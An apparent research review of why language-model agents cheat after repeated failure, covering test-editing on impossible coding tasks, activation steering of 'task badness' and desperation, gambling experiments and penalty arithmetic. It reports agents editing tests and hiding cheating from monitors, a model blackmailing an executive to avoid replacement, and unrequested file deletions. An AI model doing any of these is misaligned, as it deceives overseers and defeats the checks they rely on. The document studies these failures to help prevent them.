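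Every agent in the impossible tasks faced a failing test, including those in the "no pressure" group. The experiments therefore measured the effect of adding a story about more failure, and they do not show that failure itself is unimportant.

### Always one test short

In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a correct program passed four of the five tests. We can't tell whether being this close to the goal made agents more likely to cheat, because the experiment included no tasks in which an honest program would fail two, three or four tests. The agents' high cheating rates therefore may not reflect the near-miss effect seen in the anagram experiment, where students lied most when they were one word short of nine.

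Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by giving agents a specification with ten tests and making one, three or six of them wrong, while keeping the instructions the same. They would have to account for some shortcuts becoming harder as more tests are wrong. An agent that writes a special case for each wrong test would need six instead of one, and a reviewer would notice the longer list more easily. Rewriting the test file, however, can make every test pass at once, much as a single false tick could cover any shortfall in the anagram experiment.

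## Internal signs of failure before a model cheats

Some researchers look inside models to find out whether repeated failure changes a model's internal state or only gives it evidence that honest code will not pass. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, partly inspired by the anagram experiment, did this with three models.

Their work raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether an internal state predicts cheating, whether it causes cheating, and whether the model feels anything. The evidence for prediction is fairly good in some models and poor in others. The evidence for causation comes mostly from changes to the internal state that are much larger than any that occur naturally. Almost none of the evidence helps answer whether the model feels anything.

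### How to find a direction in a model

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of several thousand numbers, and revises the list layer by layer. These numbers are its activations. A direction is another list of the same length. To find one for failing tasks, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues averaged a model's activations over stories in which work was going badly, and subtracted the average over stories in which it was going well:

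$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{badly}} - \bar{h}_{\text{well}}$$

The projection, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, measures how far the activations *h* extend in this direction at any moment. Steering changes the activations while the model runs:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\, n\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here *n* is the length of the activations at that layer, and *α* sets the size and sign of the push.

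Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, averaging (3, 1) in the bad stories and (1, 1) in the good ones. The direction would be the difference, (2, 0), so the projection and steering involve only the first number. Activations of (4, 3) have a length of 5 and a projection of 4. Steering with *α* = −0.25 subtracts a quarter of the length, 1.25, from the first number and leaves (2.75, 3).

The models themselves wrote the 1,774 stories, which covered 50 everyday tasks such as tuning a piano, reviving a sourdough starter or merging two versions of a program. In the bad version, fixes broke other things and the remaining work grew. The instructions banned emotional language and any statement of how the work was going. None of the stories involved cheating, which matters because a direction built from examples of cheating might predict cheating only by detecting it.

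Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues call the result "task badness". To check it, they told each model that its fix had failed the tests for the *N*th time and that the test run had taken *M* seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures and leveled off at about ten failures. Raising *M* had no comparable effect, so the direction was not just tracking larger numbers.

### The rise before a hack

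The clearest pattern came from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Chinese model. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave it impossible coding tests and compared 48 runs in which it edited the tests with 48 in which it did not. Over the ten turns before the first edit, task badness rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the activations' length, compared with a rise of only 0.2 points in the runs without cheating. The two groups diverged about five turns before the edit.

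Task badness peaked at 6.5 percent just after the edit and fell to 0.8 percent by the end of the run, close to its level on a solvable version of the task. Runs that never cheated ended at 5.6 percent. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues write that hacking "relieves" the state. A simpler explanation is that the tests now passed, which should lower a measure of how badly the task was going whether or not there was any pressure to relieve.

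The rise helps predict cheating but is far from reliable. If one cheating run and one honest run are picked at random, the cheating run shows the larger rise 77 percent of the time. The level itself is much less useful, because 73 percent of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated, so an alarm set there would go off in most honest runs. An alarm based on the rise should do better, but the researchers knew when each hack had happened and could choose which turns to compare. That information would not be available when monitoring a live agent.

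The pattern did not hold in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where task badness was equally high in runs that cheated and runs that failed honestly. It therefore indicated that the agent was struggling but did not predict whether it would cheat. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because this model often acts with little written reasoning, but they have not tested this.

Google's Gemma-4-31B resembled Qwen on an impossible coding task, though less strongly. In a *CheatBench* task, a reviewer kept rejecting the agent's work, and the agent could open a competitor's version. Gemma's cheating and honest runs differed only at the moment of the hack. In most of the cheating runs, it opened the competitor's file after at most one rejection, before many failures could have accumulated.

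### Rejection with a comparison group

None of these comparisons can show that failure led to the cheating, because the runs that cheated may have differed from the start. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the task badness study, added a comparison group. The team gave an older model, Gemma 3 27B, either seven rejections of its work or seven neutral replies, and then an opportunity to misbehave. The model misbehaved 65 percent of the time after the rejections and 49 percent of the time after the neutral replies.

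Almost all of the increase came from one kind of misbehaviour, opening a forbidden answer key, which rose by 38 percentage points. Internal directions for frustration and desperation predicted misbehaviour, and each increase of one standard deviation in either raised the odds by about 30 percent. The frustration that an AI judge found in the model's written replies did not predict misbehaviour.

This is better evidence that failure matters than the previous section's experiments with invented failure histories. But a rejection still gives the model information. In one case, the model wrote "I have exhausted all logical approaches" before opening the key. This could be a sign of desperation or a reasonable summary of the situation. The effect also did not appear in an arithmetic task, where the model was no worse at correcting errors after a rejection.

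### What happened when researchers changed the state

Steering tests causation more directly, because the task and instructions stay the same. On one impossible task, unsteered Qwen cheated in 97 percent of runs. Subtracting task badness reduced this to 83 percent at *α* = −0.125, 39 percent at −0.25, 10 percent at −0.375 and zero at −0.5. On a second task, where unsteered Qwen cheated in 41 percent of runs, adding task badness raised the rate to 75 percent at +0.125 and 87 percent at +0.25.

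Qwen never cheated at a dose of −0.5, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even directly after a message that it had failed. An agent that takes its work to be finished has no reason to cheat, so the absence of cheating here is not a success. The problem had already begun at −0.375, where only 54 percent of the replies after a rejection pointed out the contradiction in the tests, compared with 99 percent at −0.25. At −0.5 Qwen still solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 attempts, so a developer who checked only solvable tasks would have missed the damage.

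The result at −0.25 is more informative. Qwen still recognized that the tests were impossible to pass, and its scores on general ability tests barely changed, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Unsteered runs typically first edited a test at turn 45, whereas the steered runs that still cheated did so at turn 62. The other steered runs kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the submission limit, and some of them might have cheated if the limit had been higher.

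Steering therefore made Qwen more persistent, but not necessarily more honest. It kept submitting fixes to tests it had already identified as contradictory, when a user would have wanted it to stop and explain. Zhong and colleagues gave their agents the option to hand the task to a human, which addresses that problem more directly.

### Bad mood or bad prospects

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted several other directions at the same strength on the first task to test whether subtracting any direction would have worked.

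| Direction subtracted from Qwen's activations (*α* = −0.25) | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard task, but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, emotional part only | 33% |
| Task badness, remaining part only | 70% |

A random direction did not change the cheating rate. The nostalgia direction, which is unrelated to the task, reduced it by 14 points, so a small part of the effect may come from adding any emotional content. The task badness direction reduced cheating significantly more than the desperation direction did. When the researchers instead added these two directions on the second task, their effects were similar (87 and 83 percent).

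The last two rows split task badness into a part that can be built from 53 emotion directions and a remainder. The emotional part accounts for about a third of the direction's squared length, but at equal strength it reduced cheating much more than the remainder did. It blends states such as desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated. Finding these emotions is surprising because the stories were supposed to contain none. Qwen may associate descriptions of repeated failure with the feelings that usually accompany them in human writing.

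### How far the steering results reach

The same experiment in GPT-OSS showed that steering in a random direction can also reduce cheating. The model had to solve programming problems that had honest solutions, but it could also call a forbidden function that returned the answer. Subtracting task badness reduced cheating from 18.7 to 4.0 percent, but one of two random directions reduced it to a single case in 146 runs. That random direction also tripled the length of the model's output and led it to solve many more problems honestly. By the researchers' preregistered rule, the reduction from subtracting task badness did not count as specific to that direction. Adding task badness did not increase cheating.

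The result replicates better in Gemma. On an impossible coding task, subtracting the task-badness direction reduced cheating from 42 to 31 percent, and subtracting it at twice the strength reduced cheating to 20 percent. Adding the direction raised cheating to 56 percent. Random directions of comparable strength made no significant difference.

Steering had no clear effect on Gemma in the *CheatBench* task. Gemma cheated in 35 percent of runs without steering, 32 percent with task badness subtracted and 43 percent with it added. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues note that the instructions did not plainly forbid using the competitor's file, and suggest that task badness drives only cheating that the model recognizes as cheating. That is plausible, but the lack of a clear effect is weak evidence for it. With 100 runs per condition, the experiment had at best an even chance of detecting an 11-point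 drop like the one the smaller dose produced on the coding task.

The larger difficulty is that task badness naturally rose by only about 2.3 percent of the activations' length before a hack, roughly a tenth of the 25 percent that the researchers added or subtracted. On the second Qwen task, adding 12.5 percent raised cheating by 34 points. If the effect were proportional, the natural rise would add only about six points. This could be an underestimate, because the researchers steered a single layer, while the natural state appears in many.

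Jhaveri and colleagues tried smaller pushes and could not reproduce the effect of rejection. Steering Gemma 3 toward desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4 points, about as much as steering in a random direction did. They consider this weak evidence against causation because their pushes were so small, but small pushes may be closer to what happens without intervention.

Separate experiments have shown that repeated failure raises task badness, that rejection makes one model break more rules, and that large pushes on task badness change how often Qwen and Gemma cheat. No experiment has yet connected these findings. Researchers could give a model rejections or neutral replies and, in half of the runs, hold task badness at its starting level. If this eliminated the extra cheating after rejection, task badness would explain it. If the cheating remained, the model would more likely be responding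 to the rejections as evidence about its chances of success.

### Desperation in Claude

The method comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and derived a direction for each emotion. In one task, Claude had to write a function that had to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The "desperate" direction rose after each failed attempt, spiked when Claude considered a shortcut that worked only for the lists in the tests, and fell once the tests had passed.

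Steering toward desperation increased cheating on a set of such tasks, and steering toward calm reduced it. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the increase was from 5 to 70 percent. They also cite a rise from 22 to 72 percent in how often the model, in a fictional company, blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic ran the blackmail test on an early version of the model and says the released version rarely behaves this way. These effects are at least as large as those in Qwen, but the models, tasks and doses differ, so we cannot tell from the figures which direction matters more.

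The emotion was not always visible in the text. When the researchers suppressed calm, Claude cheated more often and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they increased desperation, cheating rose by as much, but in some cases Claude's reasoning was composed and methodical, with no sign of distress. Jhaveri and colleagues also found that internal readings predicted misbehaviour while written frustration did not. Both findings are reasons to monitor activations as well as text.

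Making a model calmer can also make it less safe. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published with the model in April 2026, Anthropic examined destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files the user had not asked the model to delete. Steering an earlier version of the model toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made these actions more common, while steering it toward frustration or paranoia made them less common. The negative states led the model to deliberate more before acting. A developer who increased calm could therefore reduce the shortcuts that desperation may encourage after many failures, but make the model more careless at the first obstacle.

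The same report describes a case in which a model showed signs of desperation but did not fake a result. A broken tool returned no output, and Claude Mythos Preview tried 847 times to get around the problem, using methods as odd as hiding output in file names. Activation along the "desperate" direction rose gradually, and one of the model's code comments read "This is getting desperate". Near the end, it repeatedly redrafted an apology for being unable to answer. This is a single transcript, but it is consistent with the Qwen runs that reached high levels of task badness without cheating.

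### The value axis

Besides task badness, another candidate for an internal sense of how a task is going is an estimate of whether the model's current approach will succeed. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for this estimate in *The Value Axis*. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. Once the player has worked out the rule, each new rewrite reaches a point where it satisfies the rule. The value axis is the average difference in activations between the words after that point and the words before it.

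This axis also worked outside the game in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The model's position on the axis was higher when it said its answer to a mathematics problem was correct, and dropped just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Steering toward low value made the model change course more often, while steering toward high value made it stick with its approach and explain its code less.

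That seems like the reverse of task badness, because a model with low value abandons its approach, while one with high task badness abandons honest fixes sooner. But Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the axis affects cheating. Changing course is also often the right response to a failing plan, since the model might try a better algorithm or ask for help, though it might also cheat by editing the tests.

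When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the value axis in Qwen3.6-27B, it was almost exactly perpendicular to task badness, so the two directions had almost nothing in common. This may be because their copy was poor. It ranked new examples from the hidden-rule game correctly 71 percent of the time, compared with more than 95 percent for the original in the smaller model, and it did not distinguish the stories of work going well from those of work going badly. Alternatively, a model may have several unrelated signals that all look like a sense of progress. Either way, "value" and "task badness" are the researchers' interpretations of these directions, based on the texts they chose to build them.

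### Whether the model feels anything

None of these studies shows that a model feels desperate, and Anthropic says its results do not settle whether it does. The directions come largely from stories about other people. The "desperate" direction became active both when Claude read a desperate email from a character in the blackmail test and when Claude was deciding what to do. A high reading can therefore simply mean that desperation is relevant to the text.

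Some results suggest that models distinguish their own situation from other people's. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction that responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. When they steered models strongly along it, the models often chose to delete a user's photos or even their own weights, although this brought them no relief. The researchers think the direction disrupts harm avoidance more than it makes models try to escape pain, and they leave open whether any experience accompanies it. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports a related direction for how well things are going relative to a model's goals. This direction exists before reward training, which strengthens it, and the paper also makes no claim about experience.

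The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, doubt that Claude's states even function as emotions. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They argue that Claude's directions alter what it writes the way any other part of the context does, without reorganizing how it processes information. Anthropic's own finding that the directions mostly reflect the text at hand rather than a lasting mood supports their argument.

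The steering results fit this criticism less well. Steering task badness changed how long Qwen persisted and, when the steering was strong, whether it registered failure, which looks more like a change in processing than in wording. But the researchers produced those changes artificially. A model that met all of Goldenberg and Gross's conditions would have something that works like an emotion, and they are prepared to call it an emotion even if the model feels nothing.

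## Language models facing losses in gambles and investments

When a task goes badly, a language model might choose like a person who is losing, whether or not it feels anything. Researchers have tested for this with coin tosses, slot machines and investment decisions. A model can show loss aversion, risk-seeking for losses or loss chasing in these tests without breaking any rule.

### Nine models and a coin toss

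In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine chat models choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The sums ran from 20 pence to £12, and no real money was paid. A third of the gambles offered only a possible gain, a third only a possible loss, and a third could end in either. Each model made 30 sets of 90 choices.

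Prospect theory fitted the choices of eight of the nine models better than any rival formula, including expected value (the average payoff). The models' estimated loss aversion was weaker than people's, however, with coefficients from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people.

Prospect theory can fit choices better than expected value does even when they depart from expected value only slightly. Its formula gives the same answers as expected value when the loss-aversion coefficient is 1 and the value function is a straight line, and it can be adjusted to capture very small departures. Here the departures were largely in ties, where the two options were equal on average and most models preferred the sure amount. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it was better on average and at most 10 percent of the time when it was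 worse.

A loss-aversion coefficient barely above 1 is enough to make a model refuse an even bet. Suppose a model weights losses 1.05 times as heavily as gains, and its value function is otherwise linear. It refuses an even chance of winning or losing £10, because the loss counts as £10.50, but it accepts if the prize rises above £10.50. A person with a coefficient of 2 would need a prize of more than £20.

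In a version about buying shares, expected value predicted 86 percent of GPT-5-nano's choices and prospect theory predicted all of them. The whole gap came from the 184 choices, out of 1,350, in which the possible gain equalled the possible loss. The model refused all of these gambles, but the researchers' scoring rule counted a tie in expected value as a prediction to gamble.

Llama 4 Maverick had the highest coefficient, 1.59, and none of the money-based formulas fitted its choices well. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest. The other seven models had coefficients between 1.03 and 1.19, so they show hardly any loss aversion.

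The evidence on risk-seeking for losses is less direct. Marks and Vollberg fitted nine value functions, and all nine curve in the direction that makes a gamble attractive when every outcome is a loss. But they estimated those curves from gambles that could end in either a gain or a loss, while risk-seeking for losses concerns choices between a gamble and a sure loss.

The models' statements about losses did not match their choices. When asked to rate how a single outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50, most models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash gave about 50 for winning £6 or more and about −26 for losing the same amount. People doing the same task rate the two about equally. This preference for gains largely disappeared in the models' choices.

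### The same odds inside a story

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that prospect theory often predicts how models choose. Payne tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning). Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and offered a safe option, a risky one and a very risky one, all with the same expected value.

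| Scenario | Safest option chosen, gain version | Safest option chosen, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

The first three scenarios fit prospect theory, the merger and the trade route show little difference, and the career scenario shows the reverse.

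The sports result is the most dramatic but probably the least informative, because its two versions describe different situations. The score is level in the gain version. When the team instead trailed by 15 points with two minutes left, the models chose an all-out attack 86 percent of the time. A coach that far behind gains almost nothing by losing by slightly less, so attacking makes sense even without any special dislike of losses. This reasoning is closer to that of an insolvent thrift's owners than to a response to changed wording.

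When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same decisions in purely mathematical form, the framing effect disappeared. This agrees with the results of Marks and Vollberg, whose gambles contained little besides numbers. Models seem to calculate when given only numbers, but to draw on what people usually do in similar situations when given a story. Claude Sonnet 4's framing effects were nearly as large with extended reasoning as without it.

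In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models choose between bare gambles more consistently, and closer to expected value, when they reason before answering. Qwen3-4B, a small model, showed little loss aversion when it reasoned first. When prompted to act afraid, it refused every gamble that could lose money, but when prompted to act angry, it gambled even at bad odds. A negative state therefore does not always push a model toward risk, as Anthropic also found when it steered Claude Mythos Preview.

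### A slot machine that loses money

Detecting loss chasing requires observing more than one choice. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine. The machine paid three times the bet 30 percent of the time, for an average loss of 10 cents per dollar bet. Before every round, the model could stop and keep its money. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its own bet, from $5 to $100. The researchers also included or left out each of five extra pieces of text, including the true odds, an instruction to maximize reward and an instruction to set a target. Each model played all 64 combinations of betting rule and text 50 times.

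| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Part of the difference follows directly from bet size. A model can lose $100 in one large bet, but at $10 a bet it needs at least ten rounds, and the models with fixed bets stopped after two to nine rounds on average.

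Lee and colleagues therefore ran a comparison with the same maximum bet in both groups. One group had to bet the maximum or stop, and the other could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, free choice still raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the maximum, even though the group with free choice bet less per round.

Lee and colleagues then loosened the betting rules for Llama 3.1 8B in steps. The model went bankrupt in 2 percent of games when it had to make $70 bets, 5 percent when it picked one bet and had to keep it, and 85 percent when it could change its bet every round. They conclude that the danger comes from choosing a new bet after a loss.

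Loss chasing usually means raising the stakes, which does not quite describe this behaviour. After losing $70, a model that could not choose its bet size had to stake its last $30 or stop, and it usually stopped. A model that could choose was able to continue with a smaller bet, and it always did. It bet about $31 a round and lasted about 16 rounds, so it lost its money by continuing to play, not necessarily by betting more.

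The direct measure of raised stakes is also ambiguous. After a loss, freely chosen bets rose by an average of 58 percent as a share of the money left, compared with 10 percent for fixed bets. The fixed-bet figure reflects only the shrinking balance, since $10 is 10 percent of $100 but 11 percent of $90. The measure also counts every fall as zero, so a model that varied its bets at random would appear to raise them. Even after wins, the measure showed a rise of 28 percent. The gap between 58 and 28 percent suggests some loss chasing, although part of the gap arises because the balance shrinks after a loss and grows after a win.

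#### What a goal added

One of the added prompts told the model to set its own target amount and base its decisions on it. With this goal prompt, all six models used phrases about recovering losses in more games. The prompt also made games longer, which gave the models more chances to use such phrases. When Lee and colleagues counted only decisions made after a loss, the increase held for four of the six models.

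Neither count distinguishes loss chasing from warnings against it. For example, GPT-4.1-mini wrote that "we might be tempted to increase the bet to recover losses faster", then explained why this was dangerous. The word "recover" is on the researchers' list, so a keyword search would count this warning as loss chasing.

In a companion investment game, the goal prompt nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 percent. Models given a goal chose the most volatile gamble more often, and they raised their target during play in at least a quarter of their games.

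The self-set target is the closest thing in these experiments to a sales quota, but the results may not show that an unmet goal drives risk-taking. A model that has set itself a target of $150 can reach it only by betting, and the best decision in this game is not to play. The prompt did not specify whether the target or the money mattered more. As in the impossible coding tests, the instructions could explain the behaviour just as well as a human-like attachment to a goal could.

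Clearer guidance also helped here, though less completely than in the coding tests. In a separate run with a $70 maximum, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. When the models could choose their own bets, the bankruptcy rate fell from 32 to 2 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15 percent to zero in Gemma 2, but only from 82 to 47 percent in Llama 3.1.

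In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played a slot machine for 37 rounds on average in the role of a poor person and for about one round in the role of a rich person. Dubedy attributes the difference to prospect theory, but instructions are an even more obvious explanation here, because the prompt told the poor character to take calculated risks and the rich one to avoid unnecessary risk.

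Lee and colleagues also examined the activations of the two open-weight models, Llama and Gemma. One direction weakly predicted how boldly a model would bet, but adding it did not change the bets, so a signal that helps a monitor predict risky behaviour may not cause it. Adding a different direction, the average difference between bold and cautious rounds, did raise the bets.

### Money for a failing division

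People may put more money into a failing project because they chose it themselves, an effect Staw studied in his work on escalation of commitment. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted his investment task into four designs for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

In the basic design, the model gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had performed over five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. When the division it had chosen did badly, the model gave it $4.65 million on average, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the original choice. Being responsible for the failed choice made the model invest slightly less in the division, whereas people tend to invest more.

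In another design, the model advised a vice president who had made the original investment. In 500 attempts, it never endorsed a plan to put more money into the failed division. The design's other results are hard to interpret because the paper sometimes treats them as agreement with the vice president and sometimes as support for escalation.

Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages before deciding. They report that the pair escalated in 46.2 percent of cases when one copy had the final say and in 99.2 percent when the two were equals, but the published figures are inconsistent. The paper gives 0.462 and 0.992 as the average share of the money that went to one division in the two groups, and 0.487 as the average for both groups together. Because the groups were almost the same size, the combined average should be about 0.73. The 99 percent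 figure needs a reanalysis or a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

In the remaining design, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than two decades. The executive was getting divorced, had a child's college tuition to pay, might lose the job and held stock options tied to the failing division. The model gave that division an average of 69 percent of $50 million.

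This is the strongest sign of escalation in the study, but the experiment had no version without the pressures, so it cannot show that the pressures mattered. The stock options alone would give a selfish executive a reason to prop up the division, even if past decisions did not matter to that executive. The model may also have been acting out the character in the prompt, as DeepSeek seems to have done in Ozer and Nti's dilemmas.

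### Preferences copied from text

If models sometimes choose like people, they probably learned to do so from human writing. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy preferences described in a prompt.

The researchers invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would choose the larger amount, so this is no evidence about which currency people like. Both models still favoured Tenits afterwards, about as strongly as when the prompt described a real preference, such as choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. When the prompt described a real preference, the models followed it in 37.5 percent of runs if doing so did not lower the average payoff, and in 17 percent if it halved the payoff.

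The models copied loss aversion in the same way. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave them descriptions of a made-up coin-toss experiment whose participants either avoided losses or chased gains. Qwen's loss-aversion coefficient was 1.74 after the description of cautious participants and about 0.93 after the description of bold ones. GPT-4o's coefficient moved less, between about 1.24 and 1.07. The number of participants in the made-up experiment, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference.

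Real research had a similar effect. GPT-4o's loss aversion coefficient was 1.79 after it read the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown, Imai and colleagues, which reports 1.96, and 1.04 after it read a reanalysis that found almost no loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about human biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. However, their prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which is close to telling them to copy it.

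These experiments are indirect evidence about training, because the human behaviour was in the prompt. With no paper to read, GPT-4o had a coefficient of only 1.09, although its training text presumably contained many descriptions of human loss aversion. This result counts against the simplest version of the idea. Training on human text seems to give a model many ways to behave, and the prompt influences which one appears. That would also explain why Payne's models acted differently in a championship game and a career change.

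Marks and Vollberg found that Llama 3.1 405B, a base model trained only to predict text, also rated feelings about gains as more intense than feelings about losses. They suggest that this may be because positive words are more common than negative ones in human language. If so, the model learned a pattern in human writing that does not match how people feel about losing money.

### From gambles to broken rules

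Most of this evidence comes from old models. The six models in the slot machine experiment date from 2024 and 2025, as do o4-mini and the models tested by Payne and by Yechiam and Tarabeih. Marks and Vollberg also tested some newer models, which mostly follow expected value more closely. GPT-4o-mini took 54 percent of the gambles that were worse than the sure amount, whereas GPT-5.2 took at most 10 percent. Newer models are therefore probably less like people when a prompt states the odds. Whether they would also stop playing the slot machine is unknown. None of these studies includes GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or the other recent models from the coding experiments.

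Even if they did, choices in a described gamble might not predict cheating on a long task. The description gives every payoff and probability, so a model can treat the gamble as arithmetic. An agent with a failing test has to guess whether a shortcut will work, whether anyone will notice, and what the consequences of honestly reporting failure would be. The gamble also ends after one answer, whereas Qwen in the steering experiments usually edited a test only after a long series of failed fixes.

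A more basic difference is that a gamble has no forbidden option. Losses build up at the slot machine much as failures do in a long task, but a model that bets its last dollar has broken no rule. Whether an agent cheats depends partly on how much weight it gives to the rule, which a loss-aversion coefficient does not measure. Training on coding tasks may also have rewarded shortcuts, whatever the model's attitude to losses. Researchers could combine gambling with a chance to cheat by telling the agent not to edit the file that records its balance, leaving it able to do so secretly, and fixing the early rounds so that half of the agents lose and half win. If the losers edited the file more often, that would link losses to cheating, which none of the present experiments can do.

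Results so far suggest the link may be weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a coefficient of only 1.19 in Marks and Vollberg's gambles, but steering the same model toward desperation sharply increased its cheating on impossible coding tasks.

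## Why a penalty weakens as honest success becomes unlikely

An agent can learn to cheat more on hard tasks even if it has no human-like attitude to losses. Training makes a behaviour more frequent when it earns more reward than the alternatives, and honest work earns little on a task the agent can rarely solve. A penalty that makes shortcuts earn less than honest work on easy tasks may therefore be too small to do so on hard ones.

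Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Honest work passes with probability *p*. A shortcut passes with probability *q*, and a monitor, a program that looks for cheating, catches it with probability *d*. The scoring program then subtracts a penalty *c*. Honest work earns *p* on average and the shortcut earns *q − dc*, so the shortcut pays when

$$p < q - dc$$

To prevent this, the penalty must be at least (*q − p*)/*d*. The table uses invented numbers, with the shortcut passing 90 percent of the time and the monitor catching it 30 percent of the time.

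| Chance that honest work passes | Penalty needed | Shortcut's average advantage if the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 2.83 | 0.55 |
| 0% | 3.00 | 0.60 |

A penalty above 3 deters the shortcut on every task, including impossible ones. But monitors make mistakes, so a large penalty can also fall on honest attempts. If the monitor flags 10 percent of them, deterrence depends on the 20-point gap between that rate and the rate at which it flags shortcuts. The penalty needed at a 5 percent chance of honest success then rises from 2.83 to 4.25. With that penalty, an honest attempt would earn about −0.4 on average, so the agent would do better to submit nothing.

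### When the reward cannot fall below zero

Some penalties only cancel the reward. If the total cannot fall below zero, a caught shortcut earns nothing once the penalty reaches 1, and raising the penalty to 1,000 deters no further. With the same numbers, and a monitor that catches passing and failing shortcuts equally often, the shortcut still earns 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 on average. That is more than honest work earns on any task where honest work passes less than 63 percent of the time.

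An agent that would earn nothing by honest work has nothing to lose from being caught. Limited liability puts the owners of an insolvent thrift in a similar position, because they would get nothing from safe assets and would not bear the further losses if risky ones failed.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) analyses a similar model in which the agent can also conceal its cheating, which slightly lowers its payoff. The basic penalty in this model only withholds the reward. In the main example, which also uses invented numbers, the agent does best to work honestly if it is confident that it can solve the task. It does better to cheat and conceal the cheating once it thinks the task has more than an 8 percent chance of being unsolvable.

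Concealment lowers *d*, which matters more as the penalty grows. Suppose the monitor catches an open shortcut 30 percent of the time and a concealed one 10 percent of the time. Without a floor on the reward, a penalty of 3 is enough to cancel the open shortcut's average reward but leaves the concealed one with an average of 0.6. Deterring both on an impossible task would take a penalty of 9. Hochberg's example similarly requires a fine of more than 8.7 times the reward. A developer could not work out the required penalty from the monitor's reports, because they leave out the cheating it missed.

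### Paying for honest failure

Developers can also reward an agent for stopping and truthfully reporting that it could not do the task. If that reward is *r*, the agent can always get at least *r* without cheating, so the shortcut never has a higher expected reward than honesty if *r* is at least *q − dc*. With a penalty of 1, an *r* of 0.6 is enough, even on impossible tasks. If the total reward cannot fall below zero, *r* has to be 0.63.

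The drawback is that the agent may give up too soon. If it tries first and reports failure only when it has to, its expected reward is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, where *p* is the chance of success and *r* is the reward for reporting failure. With *r* at 0.6, that is 0.8 on a task with an even chance of success, compared with 0.6 for giving up at once. On a task with a 5 percent chance it is 0.62, and even a small deduction for long attempts would cancel the difference.

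Hochberg suggests that developers check a sample of the reports and give no reward for false ones. Checking too few encourages an agent to report tasks it could have solved, but checking too many makes reporting less attractive on tasks the agent is unsure about. Concealed cheating then earns the most reward on some of those tasks.

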